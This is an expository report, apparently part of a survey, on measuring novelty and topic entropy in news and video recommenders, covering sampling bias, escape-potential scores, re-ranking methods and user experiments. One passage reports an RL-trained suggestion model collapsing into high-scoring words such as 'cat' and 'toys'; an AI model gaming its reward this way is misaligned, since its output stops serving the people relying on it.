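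The choice of tags can also change the measured trend. Someone might watch equal numbers of puzzle-game videos, comedy films and rock videos, and a year later watch only games, divided equally among puzzle, sports and strategy. With the tags "games", "films" and "music", entropy falls from 1.58 bits to 0, but with genre tags it stays at 1.58 bits.

Sukiennik, Gao and Li (2024), in *Uncovering the Deep Filter Bubble*, found a milder version of this in real data. For a year, they followed 400,000 people who had joined a Chinese short-video app on the same day. Each video had labels at three levels, with 58 broad categories, 326 narrower ones and just over 500 at the finest level. For each week, they calculated each person's coverage, the share of a level's categories that the person saw, excluding videos they skipped immediately.

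Coverage of the broad categories fell towards the end of the year. Coverage at the middle level rose enough to offset part of that fall, and coverage at the finest level stayed roughly constant. Sukiennik and colleagues concluded that a filter bubble was forming at the broad level, not at the middle level and only minimally at the finest. A study with only one set of labels would have reported just one of these results for the whole app. The opposite pattern, which Sukiennik and colleagues call a "deep" filter bubble, is also possible. For example, someone might keep seeing sport while the sport narrows from many kinds to football alone, and then to a single team.

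### Supply, exposure and engagement

Researchers can calculate entropy for everything a site publishes (its supply), for what the system shows a person, or for what the person opens. Suppose the reader's ten clicks came from a feed of 20 articles, which the app selected from 100 published that week:

| Set | Politics | Sport | Business | Food | Science | Entropy | Effective topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
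| Supply | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 2.12 bits | 4.4 |
| Exposure | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.69 bits | 3.2 |
| Engagement | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.30 bits | 2.5 |

A feed with an entropy of 1.69 bits looks narrow compared with this week's supply. But in an election week, the site might publish 70 politics articles, ten each on sport and business, and five each on food and science. Supply entropy would then be 1.46 bits, and the same feed would be more varied than the site. Wang and colleagues note that evidence on filter bubbles differs between platforms and metrics.

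Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, compared exposure with engagement in a mobile news app. The logs, from January to June 2026, contained 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks. Park pooled all users and calculated normalised entropy, in which 1 means that every category present has an equal share. Entropy was 0.835 for recommended articles and 0.540 for clicked ones. The largest category made up 37% of recommendations and 69% of clicks.

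The two entropy figures describe largely different articles, so we can't conclude from them that the app offered variety and its users turned it down. People found most of their articles outside the recommendation lists, with 65% of clicks coming through headline sections. Of all clicks made on days when the user had a logged recommendation list, only 11% went to articles on that list. The exposure figure also covers every article the system put on a list, whether or not it appeared on the screen.

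Pooling also has the drawback of measuring only aggregate diversity. If two people each read a single, different topic, their pooled clicks look diverse. Park therefore calculated entropy separately for each user. On average, the entropy of recommendations was 0.288 higher than that of clicks, but much of that gap reflected how few clicks people made.

### Why a few clicks look narrow

Entropy tends to be too low in a small sample, because a few items can't represent every topic in the mix they came from. For example, a feed divided equally among four topics has an entropy of 2 bits. If a reader clicks on two of its articles at random, there is a one-in-four chance that both share a topic, which gives her clicks an entropy of 0 bits. Otherwise the entropy is 1 bit. Her average is 0.75 bits, although she has no preference for any topic.

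| Random clicks | Average entropy of the clicks |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 bits |
| 5 | 1.46 bits |
| 10 | 1.75 bits |
| 100 | 1.98 bits |

Someone comparing her five clicks with the hundreds of articles in her feed would find a gap of about half a bit and might wrongly attribute it to her tastes. The same error can make a new user's interests look narrower than a long-standing user's, or make people's interests seem to broaden as they use an app more.

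Downsampling corrects the comparison by giving both sets the same number of items. For someone with five clicks, the researcher draws five articles at random from everything the system recommended to that person, calculates their entropy, and repeats this many times. The researcher then compares the average with the entropy of the clicks. In the example above, both would be about 1.46 bits, so the false gap would disappear. The method doesn't reveal the true breadth of anyone's interests, and it is useless for a person with one click, since a single article always has an entropy of 0.

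Park made 300 draws for each user. Among the 284 people with at least five clicks, the average gap was 0.032 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.054). Among those with at least ten clicks, it was 0.010. Downsampling doesn't account for all of the fall from 0.288, because that figure also included people with fewer than five clicks, who tend to have the largest false gaps. Small-sample bias is negligible with more than 17,000 clicks, so the pooled difference between 0.835 and 0.540 needs another explanation, such as the greater weight that pooling gives to people who click a lot.

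Clicks were still more concentrated than recommendations on another measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). The HHI is the sum of squared category shares, or 1 minus the Gini-Simpson index, so a higher value means more concentration. After downsampling, it was 0.082 higher for clicks among the 251 users with the fullest records. This means two random picks from a person's clicks were about 8 percentage points more likely to share a category than two from an equally large sample of that person's recommendations.

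The two results are compatible because Park normalised entropy by the number of categories present in each sample. Suppose the system recommends two articles on each of five topics, and a reader clicks five articles on each of two topics. Both sets are perfectly even, so both have a normalised entropy of 1 and the gap is zero, but the HHI is 0.2 for the recommendations and 0.5 for the clicks. Normalising this way hides the loss of topics that a study of narrowing is meant to detect. The effective number of topics shows that loss, falling from 5 for the recommendations to 2 for the clicks.

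### Measuring whether people can leave a bubble

Even an accurate entropy score doesn't show why a feed is narrow. In *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, a 2026 AAAI paper, Feng, Xu and colleagues make this objection to entropy, category counts and the share of the top genre. One person may see mostly football because the system has correctly learned her tastes, and another because it keeps showing him whatever he clicks. Their feeds can have the same entropy, although only the second person is stuck in a filter bubble. In Feng and colleagues' simulation, making users more adventurous affected the diversity of their feeds more than switching recommenders did.

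They propose a measure called Bubble Escape Potential, which compares what the same system shows to people who behave differently. A language model plays 200 users, with tastes drawn from real viewing or reading histories. In one run, the prompt encourages these users to explore and to choose some items outside their tastes. In the other, it encourages them to rely on the system's suggestions. Each run lasts eight rounds, and the recommender retrains on the new choices after every round. The score for a round is

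escape potential = total topics shown to exploring users / total topics shown to passive users

where "total topics" means the number of distinct categories in each user's recommendations, added up over all users. The final score is the average over the eight rounds. If exploring users see 12 genres each and passive users see 9, the score is 1.33. A score near 1 means that exploring makes little difference, which Feng and colleagues interpret as a severe bubble.

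On film data, a recommender called TiCoSeRec included the film a user watched next in its top 20 suggestions 25.7% of the time, and its escape potential was 1.24. Random recommendations almost never included that film, but their escape potential was higher, at 1.35. Feng and colleagues see this as a dilemma in which more accurate systems are harder to escape.

The score for random recommendations is odd, however, because it should be about 1. Random suggestions don't depend on what users do, so both groups should see equally many genres. A likely explanation is that the exploring users had the highest activity setting and the passive users the lowest. Recommendations arrived a page at a time, so more active users would see more pages, and therefore more genres, under any system. If so, unequal numbers of items distort this measure as they do raw entropy, and downsampling would help here too.

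The ratio can also fall when everyone's feed gets wider. If the system adds two random genres to both feeds in the example above, the ratio drops from 12/9 = 1.33 to 14/11 = 1.27. This may partly explain a result that Feng and colleagues call counter-intuitive. When they replaced up to 30% of a system's recommendations with random items, its escape potential fell slightly and recovered only when about 70% were random.

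Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaAct*, adapted the idea for real video apps. They trained software agents to imitate two people's viewing habits and let each agent watch 400 videos. They then reversed its behaviour, so that it watched for longest what it would previously have skipped, and ran it for another 400. Their version of escape potential is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the topic mixes in the two phases, which is itself a difference of entropies:

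escape potential = H(average of the two mixes) − average of the two entropies

The score runs from 0, when the mixes are identical, to 1, when they have no topic in common. For one agent, it was 0.34 on Bilibili, 0.29 on Douyin and 0.27 on Kuaishou. For the other, it was 0.27, 0.11 and 0.24.

This version measures how much a feed changes, whether or not it gets broader. A feed that switches from only football to only cookery scores the maximum of 1, although its entropy is 0 in both phases. Some change would also occur without a reversal, because new videos appear and each phase is only a sample. A second phase with the agent's behaviour unchanged would show how much of each score comes from this variation.

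## When the two scores agree and when they conflict

A reader who has never opened a science article raises both her new-topic score and her topic entropy by opening one. If she then reads nothing but science, the two scores can conflict. Their definitions determine when they agree and when they conflict, so we can work out most of this by arithmetic, without data on readers.

### Adding one article

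Suppose a reader has clicked n articles, of which nₖ are on topic k. Each topic's share is nₖ/n, and substituting these shares into the entropy formula gives

H = log n − (1/n) Σ nₖ log nₖ

The first term is the entropy she would have if every click were on a different topic. The second subtracts for repetition. If she clicks one more article, on topic j, only that topic's term in the sum changes. It grows by

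(nⱼ + 1) log(nⱼ + 1) − nⱼ log nⱼ

This repetition penalty is 0 for an unseen topic, 2 bits for a second click on a topic and 2.75 bits for a third, and it keeps rising. Everything else in the formula changes by the same amount whichever topic she picks, so the topic with the lowest penalty gives the highest entropy. An unseen topic always has the lowest penalty.

*One step entropy variation in sequential sampling of species* (Martínez and Santibáñez, 2023) proves an equivalent result for ecologists who record one animal or plant at a time. It multiplies the gap between the entropy and its maximum, log n, by the number of observations. The product equals the sum in the formula above, and it stays constant only when the next observation is a new species.

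The reader from the previous section had clicked six politics articles, three on sport and one on food, with an entropy of 1.30 bits. Her eleventh click could have these effects:

| Topic of next article | Earlier clicks | Repetition cost (bits) | Change in entropy (bits) | New-topic score | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0 | 0 | +0.32 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Food | 1 | 2.00 | +0.14 | 0 | 0.50 |
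| Sport | 3 | 3.25 | +0.03 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Politics | 6 | 4.14 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.14 |

The change in entropy is the article's marginal entropy. Both scores rank science first, but the new-topic score is the same for the other three topics, while marginal entropy is higher for those she has read less. The graded score, 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of her earlier clicks on the topic, gives the same order as marginal entropy for any history, because both fall as n rises. For one reader choosing one article, the scores never rank two articles in opposite orders.

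The two scores can conflict when researchers compare different readers. If another reader has clicked 100 articles in the same proportions as the first, a science article still scores 1 for novelty but adds only 0.07 bits of entropy. That is half of what a food article, which scores 0 for novelty, adds for the first reader. Huang and colleagues set entropy to zero for WeChat users who had clicked nothing in the previous month. Such a user's first click gets the full new-topic score, but its marginal entropy is 0 because a history with one article has no spread across topics.

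### When a familiar topic raises entropy

Entropy is the average surprise of the topics in a history, so it tends to rise when the next article is more surprising than average. The rule of thumb is that a click on topic j raises entropy if

−log pⱼ > H

where pⱼ is the topic's share before the click. The reader's entropy is 1.30 bits. Politics has a surprise of 0.74 bits, so another politics article lowers it. Sport, at 1.74 bits, and food, at 3.32, both raise it.

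Dividing the difference between the two sides by n + 1 gives an estimate of the change. For food, the estimate is (3.32 − 1.30)/11 = 0.18 bits, and the exact change is 0.14 bits. Statisticians call the difference an influence function, and *Efficient multivariate entropy estimation via k-nearest neighbour distances* (2016) gives the same expression for continuous data. The estimate doesn't work for an unseen topic because its surprise would be infinite.

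The estimate is never too low, because entropy is a concave function of the shares. A click on a topic with below-average surprise therefore always lowers entropy, but a click on one slightly above the average may lower it too. Suppose someone has read one politics article and one sport article. Each topic has a surprise of 1 bit, equal to the entropy, but a third click on either topic reduces entropy to 0.92 bits. A fourth click, on the other topic, brings it back to 1 bit. Martínez and Santibáñez use this sequence to show that entropy can rise or fall as a sample grows.

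### Lists of four articles

The scores can conflict when a feed shows several articles at once, as feeds usually do. The table compares five lists that an app might show the same reader. Each new-topic score is the average over a list, with her history fixed at the original ten clicks. The last column assumes that she reads all four articles in the list.

| List | New-topic score | List entropy (bits) | History entropy afterwards (bits) |
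|---|---|---|---|
| Four science | 1.00 | 0 | 1.79 |
| Two politics, one sport, one food | 0 | 1.50 | 1.38 |
| One each of politics, sport, food and science | 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.69 |
| Three science, one food | 0.75 | 0.81 | 1.88 |
| Four different new topics | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.36 |

The all-science list has the highest possible novelty and the lowest possible list entropy. The list with one article on each topic has much higher entropy, but only a quarter of it is new to her. The even list is better if the app's designers want variety on the screen, but the all-science list gives her a more varied reading history (1.79 bits against 1.69), because her history already contains plenty of politics and the even list adds more.

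Either list can therefore count as more "diverse", depending on which set of articles the researcher measures. Vargas and Castells noted the same dependence for distance-based scores. Their formula measures novelty when it compares an item with the person's profile, and diversity when it compares the item with the rest of the list.

Adding more articles on the same new topic soon stops raising the entropy of her history. The four science articles add 0.32, 0.11, 0.05 and 0.01 bits in turn, and a fifth would lower entropy slightly. Replacing one of the four with a food article therefore gives a higher entropy, 1.88 bits. Two science articles and two food articles would also give 1.88 bits, the highest she can reach by adding four articles on these topics.

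Part of the conflict comes from holding the history fixed. If the history updates after every article, only the first science article is new, and the all-science list scores 0.25, the same as the even list. Counting each new topic once has the same effect. Under either convention, repeating science doesn't raise the new-topic score, and list entropy can break the tie in favour of the even list.

### When a feed has to choose

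The last list in the table has the maximum novelty and the maximum list entropy, so the two aims don't always compete. Whether they do depends on how many new topics the reader would accept, compared with the number of slots to fill. For a list of four articles, and a reader with at least three familiar topics, the choices are:

| New topics she would accept | Highest list entropy if every article is on a new topic (bits) | Highest new-topic score if list entropy is 2 bits |
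|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 or more | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The two scores can't conflict in a list with one slot, because any single article has a list entropy of 0. They conflict when there are more slots than acceptable new topics, because the app must then repeat a new topic or return to a familiar one. A longer feed needs more acceptable new topics to avoid this choice, but each substitution affects its novelty score less. Replacing one new-topic article with a familiar one lowers the score by 0.25 in a list of four and by 0.025 in a list of forty.

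Someone who clicks as little as the average WeChat user usually has plenty of unread topics left. But Huang and colleagues found that the odds of clicking an article on a new topic were only about half (0.518 times) those for a familiar one, after they adjusted for the article's position and popularity and for traits of the user. A person would therefore probably accept far fewer new topics than they have unread tags.

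A recommender can ease the conflict by finding more new topics that people like. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system that used Google's Gemini language model to suggest new interests to people on a short-video platform with billions of users, and improved the suggestions using their feedback. In live tests, the system's recommendations were more novel and of better quality than those of the platform's existing exploration models.

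Vargas and Castells found both conflict and agreement in their experiments, although they measured distances between items instead of topic entropy. They reordered a system's film recommendations to favour unpopular films, which moved the list slightly further from each user's profile but made the films more alike, reducing the average distance within the list from 0.716 to 0.656. When they did the same with musical artists on Last.fm, both distances rose, and the distance within the list went from 0.886 to 0.949.

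Favouring unpopular films didn't produce lists that were both newer to the user and more varied, but a different reordering method, adapted from web search, did. It raised the distance from the user's profile from 0.763 to 0.808 and the distance within the list from 0.716 to 0.829.

*Exploration on Demand* (2025) also reports that the two scores agree. Its recommender has a setting that makes it recommend items beyond a user's most familiar interests. For lists of ten items and user histories of fifty, turning the setting on reduced the similarity between items from 0.34 to 0.26 and raised a score for unexpectedness from 0.67 to 0.73.

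### Why novelty runs out and entropy doesn't

If a reader's history includes everything they have read, each topic can be new to them only once. *Bayesian nonparametric modelling of sequential discoveries* (2020) uses a yes-or-no indicator like the new-topic score, whose values add up to the number of distinct kinds seen so far. On WeChat, this total could never exceed 60, the number of topics. Someone who had read about all 60 would score 0 on every later article, but would keep the maximum entropy of 5.91 bits if they divided their reading equally among the topics. A neglected topic could count as new again only if the history covered a shorter window, such as the past month.

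Novelty becomes rare long before a reader has seen everything. Suppose her tastes are fixed and each click is a random draw from them. Grabchak, Marcon and colleagues (2017), in *The generalized Simpson's entropy is a measure of biodiversity*, give the chance that the next observation is new after r earlier ones:

chance of a new topic = Σ p(1 − p)ʳ

If a user picks each topic with a fixed probability p, independently of her earlier clicks, the chance that she has missed that topic after r clicks is (1 − p)ʳ. The chance that her next click is on a new topic is the sum of p(1 − p)ʳ over all topics. If her tastes are 60% politics, 30% sport and 10% food, this chance is 54% after one click, 12% after five, 4% after ten and 0.05% after fifty. Meanwhile, the entropy of her history settles near 1.30 bits.

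This formula also connects the two scores. The statistician Anne Chao had worked on estimating entropy since the 1970s, and Chao (2016), in *My Entropy 'Pearl'*, describes the breakthrough as realising that entropy depends only on the rates at which new species turn up. If Δᵣ is the chance of a new topic after r clicks, the relationship is

H (in nats) = Δ₁/1 + Δ₂/2 + Δ₃/3 + …

For the same reader, entropy is 0.54 + 0.324/2 + 0.214/3 + … = 0.90 nats, or 1.30 bits. The expected new-topic score is one term of this series without its divisor, and it shrinks as she reads more. Entropy is the sum of the whole series, so it doesn't depend on how much she has read.

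Chao also describes a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed in wartime codebreaking. It estimates the chance that the next click is on a new topic as the share of clicks so far on topics that appear exactly once. In the history of six politics, three sport and one food, only food appears once, so the estimate is 1 in 10. The formula with fixed tastes gave 4% because it assumed that no topics existed beyond those three.

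A reader can also discover a new topic in a month when her entropy falls. If she adds one science article and ten politics articles to her original ten clicks, she has read about four topics instead of three, but her entropy drops from 1.30 to 1.12 bits. The extra politics articles lower it by more than the science article raises it.

Repetition has a similar effect on music listening. *The Dynamics of Exploration on Spotify* (Mok, Way and colleagues, 2022) followed 100,000 paying American listeners for four years. It counted a discovery whenever someone played a track for the first time, and measured diversity with the song-similarity score described earlier. The correlation between discovery and diversity was only 0.19 over the whole period. Listeners aged 18 to 24 discovered fewer tracks per play than older listeners, but by the later years their listening was more diverse than that of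 people over 45.

These results don't contradict the derivation, because it requires both scores to use the same labels. Mok and colleagues count the first play of an unfamiliar punk song as a discovery even if the listener has played punk for years, though it adds little to the range of styles. They also found only weak relationships between discovery and diversity when they measured diversity as entropy over genres. Platforms shouldn't assume they are broadening people's tastes just because people play more new items.

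### Why two results can be one piece of evidence

The new-topic score and marginal entropy overlap heavily when a study computes them from the same tags and click history. For any reader with at least one earlier click, an article on a new topic gets the highest possible value on both. An algorithm that shows people more new topics will therefore usually raise both averages, even if nothing else about the feed changes, so a rise in both is only slightly stronger evidence than a rise in one.

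In the WeChat experiment, Huang and colleagues treat non-redundancy and diversity as two dimensions of novelty, and the two moved in the same direction in every comparison where they found a difference. Their diversity measure is the average marginal entropy of individual articles, each compared with the user's history from before the experiment. That average can't detect repetition within a feed. For the reader with ten clicks, four science articles average +0.32 bits, the same as four articles on different new topics. The list with one article on each of politics, sport, food and science averages +0.11. A higher score therefore shows that articles differed more from users' past reading, but not that they differed from one another.

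The overlap also affects how to read the click results. Huang and colleagues report odds ratios of 0.518 for new topics and 0.249 for diversity. The lower ratio doesn't necessarily mean that diversity puts people off far more, because it may be for one whole unit of entropy, as is usual for a continuous score. That is a much larger change than a single article normally makes. In the ten-click example, a science article adds 0.38 bits more than a politics article. For that difference, the diversity ratio would be 0.59 if the study measured entropy in bits, or 0.70 if it used nats, so people's reluctance to click would look similar on both measures.

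Researchers learn more by pairing the new-topic score with the entropy of the recommended list. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026) takes a similar approach using distances. Its novelty score is the share of ten recommendations that a person wouldn't expect from their history, and its diversity score is the average distance between those ten. One score can rise while the other falls because novelty compares the recommendations with the person's history, while diversity compares them with each other.

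List entropy still includes some of the same information as the new-topic score, but the rule for splitting broad topics into finer ones can separate it. Treat "new" and "familiar" as two broad groups:

list entropy = entropy of the new/familiar split + average entropy within the two groups

The average weights each group by its share of the list. In the even list, one article is new and three are familiar. The split between new and familiar contributes 0.81 bits, and the three familiar topics contribute 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, for a total of 2 bits. The all-science list has no entropy from the split or within the groups, while a list of four different new topics has all 2 bits within the "new" group. The new-topic score determines the entropy of the split, so topic entropy adds information only about the variety within each group.

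The new-topic score and topic entropy aren't independent if they use the same topic labels. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels some of a football fan's match reports as "travel", a topic she has never read about. A feed of only match reports would then appear to contain a new topic and a wider mix of topics, so the same mistake would raise both scores.

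## Building both scores into a ranking, and the cost in relevance

Engineers who want a feed to score well on novelty or diversity often leave the relevance model alone and reorder its output. A re-ranker takes the candidates that survived the earlier stages and fills the screen one slot at a time. In each slot it puts the article with the highest combined score:

score = relevance + a × new-topic score + b × gain in list entropy

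The engineer chooses the weights a and b. The gain in list entropy is how much the topic entropy of the list so far would change if this article were added. The procedure is greedy, meaning it picks the best article for the current slot without looking ahead. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Waste It* that companies often add diversity this way, combining relevance with entropy over hand-tuned categories.

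There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten articles from a thousand, but a greedy re-ranker can pick ten by computing fewer than 10,000 scores. It may miss the best list, since an early pick can rule out a better combination.

### Three slots and six articles

The reader in this example has clicked six articles on politics, three on sport and one on food. Her app fills three slots from six candidate articles. Two are on politics (relevance 0.90 and 0.85), one on sport (0.70), one on food (0.50) and two on science (0.40 and 0.38). Only science is new to her. Each bonus has a weight of 0.6.

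| Ranking rule | List | Total relevance | Articles on new topics | List entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | Politics, politics, sport | 2.45 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Relevance and novelty bonus | Science, science, politics | 1.68 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Relevance and entropy bonus | Politics, sport, food | 2.10 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Relevance and both bonuses | Science, politics, sport | 2.00 | 1 | 1.58 |

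The novelty bonus raises the science articles' scores to 1.00 and 0.98, above everything else. The resulting list has 31% less total relevance and is as repetitive as before.

The size of the entropy bonus depends on the articles already in the list. The first article gets no bonus, because a list of one has no entropy. In the second slot, any topic except politics adds 1 bit, worth 0.6, so a sport article takes it. In the third, another politics article would lower entropy slightly and score 0.80, while a food article adds 0.58 bits and scores 0.85.

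With both bonuses, the six candidates score as follows:

| Slot | Politics (0.90) | Politics (0.85) | Sport | Food | Science (0.40) | Science (0.38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.50 | **1.00** | 0.98 |
| 2 | **1.50** | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.10 | – | 0.98 |
| 3 | – | 0.80 | **1.05** | 0.85 | – | 0.93 |

With the novelty bonus alone, the re-ranker would have picked the second science article, but that article adds no entropy once the first is in the list. Adding the entropy bonus therefore raises total relevance from 1.68 to 2.00, because the re-ranker no longer fills two slots with the same new topic.

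A small weight may change only the order of the articles. With the entropy bonus alone, a weight between 0.15 and 0.52 moves sport above the second politics article, but the reader still gets the same three. The right weight also depends on the units of entropy, so a weight that works in one system can't simply be copied to another. If the engineer measured entropy in nats and kept the weight at 0.6, the effective weight would be 0.42 per bit and food would drop out again.

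### Penalising repetition

Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed a rule for search engines that recommender systems later adopted. They called it maximal marginal relevance, or MMR:

score = λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest item already chosen

Setting λ to 1 gives a pure relevance ranking, and setting it to 0 gives the most varied list. If similarity is 1 for articles that share a topic and 0 otherwise, λ = 0.7 gives the reader politics, sport and food, the same list as the entropy bonus. At λ = 0.8, the second politics article keeps its place.

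Carbonell and Goldstein call what MMR rewards "novelty", but it is difference from the rest of the list, which this report calls diversity. MMR has no bonus for topics missing from a person's history, so a science article gets no advantage over a food article for being new to the reader. Carbonell and Goldstein tested MMR with five students, four of whom chose it over the ordinary ranking for a search task. They advised starting a search with λ near 0.3 to see what is there, then raising it to about 0.7 to focus.

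Ziegler, McNee and colleagues (2005), in *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification*, used ranks instead of scores. Their method starts from the 50 most relevant books and keeps the first. For each later slot, it ranks the remaining books by how little they resemble those already chosen, then merges the two rankings:

merged rank = (1 − Θ) × relevance rank + Θ × dissimilarity rank

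The book with the lowest merged rank is selected. At Θ = 0.4, a book that is 12th for relevance and 1st for dissimilarity gets 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 1 = 7.6. It ranks ahead of a book that is 3rd for relevance but 20th for dissimilarity, which gets 9.8. Merging ranks avoids combining scores that have different units, but a tiny gap in relevance between neighboring books then counts as much as a huge one.

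### Matching a person's own mix

Instead of the most even mix, a re-ranker can aim for the mix a person has chosen in the past. Steck (2018), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, calls this calibration. Someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films should get a list that is about 70% romance and 30% action. Steck, who worked at Netflix, measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

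miscalibration = Σ p × log(p / q)

Here p is a genre's share of the person's history and q is its share of the list. Steck blends 1% of p into q, because a genre missing from the list would otherwise make the miscalibration infinite. The re-ranker picks films greedily to maximise (1 − λ) × total relevance − λ × miscalibration. A higher λ gives calibration more weight, the reverse of its role in MMR.

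For the news reader, the list of politics, politics and sport has a miscalibration of 0.37 nats. Politics, sport and food scores better, at 0.20, even though it gives politics far less than its usual 60%, because the formula heavily penalizes lists that omit a small interest entirely. Science, politics and sport scores 0.78, since science takes the slot food could have had. With ten slots, the app could match her history exactly, with six articles on politics, three on sport and one on food, and the list would have the same entropy as her history, 1.30 bits.

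Steck tested the method on film ratings from MovieLens. Recall is the share of a user's hidden films that appeared in the top ten.

| λ | Recall | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.209 | 0.677 |
| 0.2 | 0.209 | 0.465 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.274 |
| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.128 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

Removing the first third of the miscalibration did not visibly reduce recall. Removing 60% reduced recall by 5%, and removing nearly all of it reduced recall by more than half. *Calibrated Recommendations for Users with Decaying Attention* (2023) adds that the mix should be right within each session, because a person who gets a badly unbalanced list today may leave before later lists balance it out.

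Calibration preserves small interests but adds no new ones, and Steck warns that it may keep people in a filter bubble. To counter this, Steck suggests blending the person's shares with a second distribution that includes every genre. If the news app has ten topics and gives half the weight to an even split across them, each of the seven topics the reader has never opened gets a target of 5%, and politics falls from 60% to 35%.

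A re-ranker can also vary how much diversity each person gets. Di Noia, Rosati and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Multi-attribute Diversity for Recommender Systems*, used the entropy of people's past choices to estimate their appetite for variety in each attribute separately, since someone may read a single genre by many authors. They also counted how many items each person had rated, because a high or low entropy means little after five books. The simpler version of their method splits people at the median on both measures and gives each of the four resulting groups its own weight for diversity.

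On film and book ratings, plain MMR made lists more varied but less accurate. The most accurate versions of the adaptive method made lists more varied than the original recommendations with no loss of accuracy. The settings that worked best usually gave the most variety to people with high entropy and long histories. The comparison somewhat favours the adaptive method, because Di Noia and colleagues selected the best settings for each method, and the adaptive method had five settings to tune while MMR had one.

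The bigger problem is that past choices don't reliably show how much variety a person wants. People choose from what a system shows them, so someone with a narrow feed will have low topic entropy even if they would have liked more variety. An adaptive re-ranker would then give that person less variety than others, which would keep their entropy low.

### Exploring new interests

A fixed novelty bonus treats every unread topic alike, and it never goes away if the person ignores the topic. Exploration is more selective. The system shows some items partly to find out whether the person likes them. Many systems use a bandit algorithm, which estimates both how much a person will like an item and how uncertain that estimate is. One common version ranks items by adding the uncertainty to the estimate. If science has an estimate of 0.40, give or take 0.40, it scores 0.80 and ranks above sport, which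 scores 0.75 from an estimate of 0.70, give or take 0.05. Each time the person ignores a science article, the estimate for science falls and becomes more certain, so science soon drops down the list.

A bandit learns only from its own platform's data, so engineers at Google and YouTube have used language models to predict which new interests might suit someone. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* describes one such system for short videos. One model takes two clusters of videos from a person's history and suggests clusters that would be new to them, generating five times as many as the system needs. A second model, trained on how users responded to earlier suggestions, selects the most promising, and an ordinary recommender picks videos from those clusters.

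The engineers first used reinforcement learning to train a single model to make suggestions that were both novel and appealing. After 5,000 training steps, the share of its answers in the correct format had fallen from over 99% to 2%, and it kept proposing high-scoring words such as "cat" and "toys". When they used two models instead, people watched more of what the system suggested, but novelty fell slightly. They measured novelty as the share of impressions from clusters the person had never engaged with, which is the average new-topic score of everything the person was shown.

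Later systems use richer descriptions of the person or the video. *Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM* (2025) reports a test of more than 30 days in which, among the recommenders compared, a model that could also process video frames increased novelty the most. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, had a model write a short summary of each viewer's interests and suggest a related new topic for each one. They found that satisfaction and exploration both increased. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024) describes a YouTube experiment that diversified by intent, mixing videos for people who want something familiar with videos for people who want something new. This makes the balance between new and familiar a separate target from the number of topics.

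Exploration is hard to evaluate. People tend to click familiar topics more, as the WeChat users did, so exploration tends to reduce clicks at once, while any benefit comes later. Su, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, found that ordinary A/B tests, which compare randomly chosen groups of users, often show exploration to be neutral or harmful to engagement. They argue that such tests miss a long-term benefit because exploration increases the range of content the system can recommend well. If both groups share the same system, the group without exploration may benefit from what the system learned from the other group.

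*PIE* (2023) separated the two effects by giving some users exploratory content without letting the system learn from their responses. Even then, a measure of connections between users and creators rose by 0.55%. Exploration also spread impressions more evenly over interests. This increased aggregate diversity, but it doesn't show that each person's feed became broader.

### What diversity cost in tests with people

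Ziegler and colleagues compared an offline test, which checks recommendations against past ratings, with the opinions of people who saw the lists. Offline, diversification reduced the accuracy of both recommenders. One recommended books similar to those a person had liked (item-based), and the other recommended books liked by similar readers (user-based). They then asked 2,125 members of the book-sharing site BookCrossing to judge one list of ten books each. The lists came in twelve versions, six for each recommender, with Θ between 0 and 0.9.

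As Θ rose, people generally rated the individual books lower. With the item-based recommender, however, their satisfaction with the whole list rose to a peak at Θ = 0.4, then fell, and at 0.9 it was lower than for the original list. With the user-based recommender, diversification made no measurable difference to satisfaction. The peak at 0.4 was significant only at p < 0.1, with roughly 177 people per version, so the best setting is uncertain. Up to Θ = 0.4, no more than three of the ten books changed on average, so a small amount of diversification was enough to affect how people judged a list.

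An experiment on the Dutch news site NU.nl measured clicks instead of opinions. According to Verachtert, Falk and Bauer (2026), in *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates*, the site's editors feared that personalisation would narrow the topics people saw. The team first tried interleaving, which takes the most relevant article from each of the site's six topics in turn. They also tried a method that ignores topic labels. To fill five slots, it starts with the ten most relevant articles and repeatedly deletes the one whose text is most similar to the rest. One version compared texts by their words, and another by their meaning, using the language model BERT.

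For two weeks in January 2025, the site randomly divided its users into four groups:

| Method | Most common number of topics in top five | Average text similarity | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diversification | 2 | 0.17 | 11.61% |
| Interleaving by topic | 5 | 0.16 | 10.74% |
| Text similarity, by words | 2 | 0.13 | 11.62% |
| Text similarity, by BERT | 3 | 0.11 | 11.91% |

Diversification raised click-through in this experiment only when the system measured diversity by meaning. The method that increased topic entropy the most reduced clicks. There were only six topics, including one for games and other interactive items and one labelled "Other", so interleaving often had to include something the person didn't want. It could also leave near-duplicates, since articles about the same celebrity might appear under three different topics.

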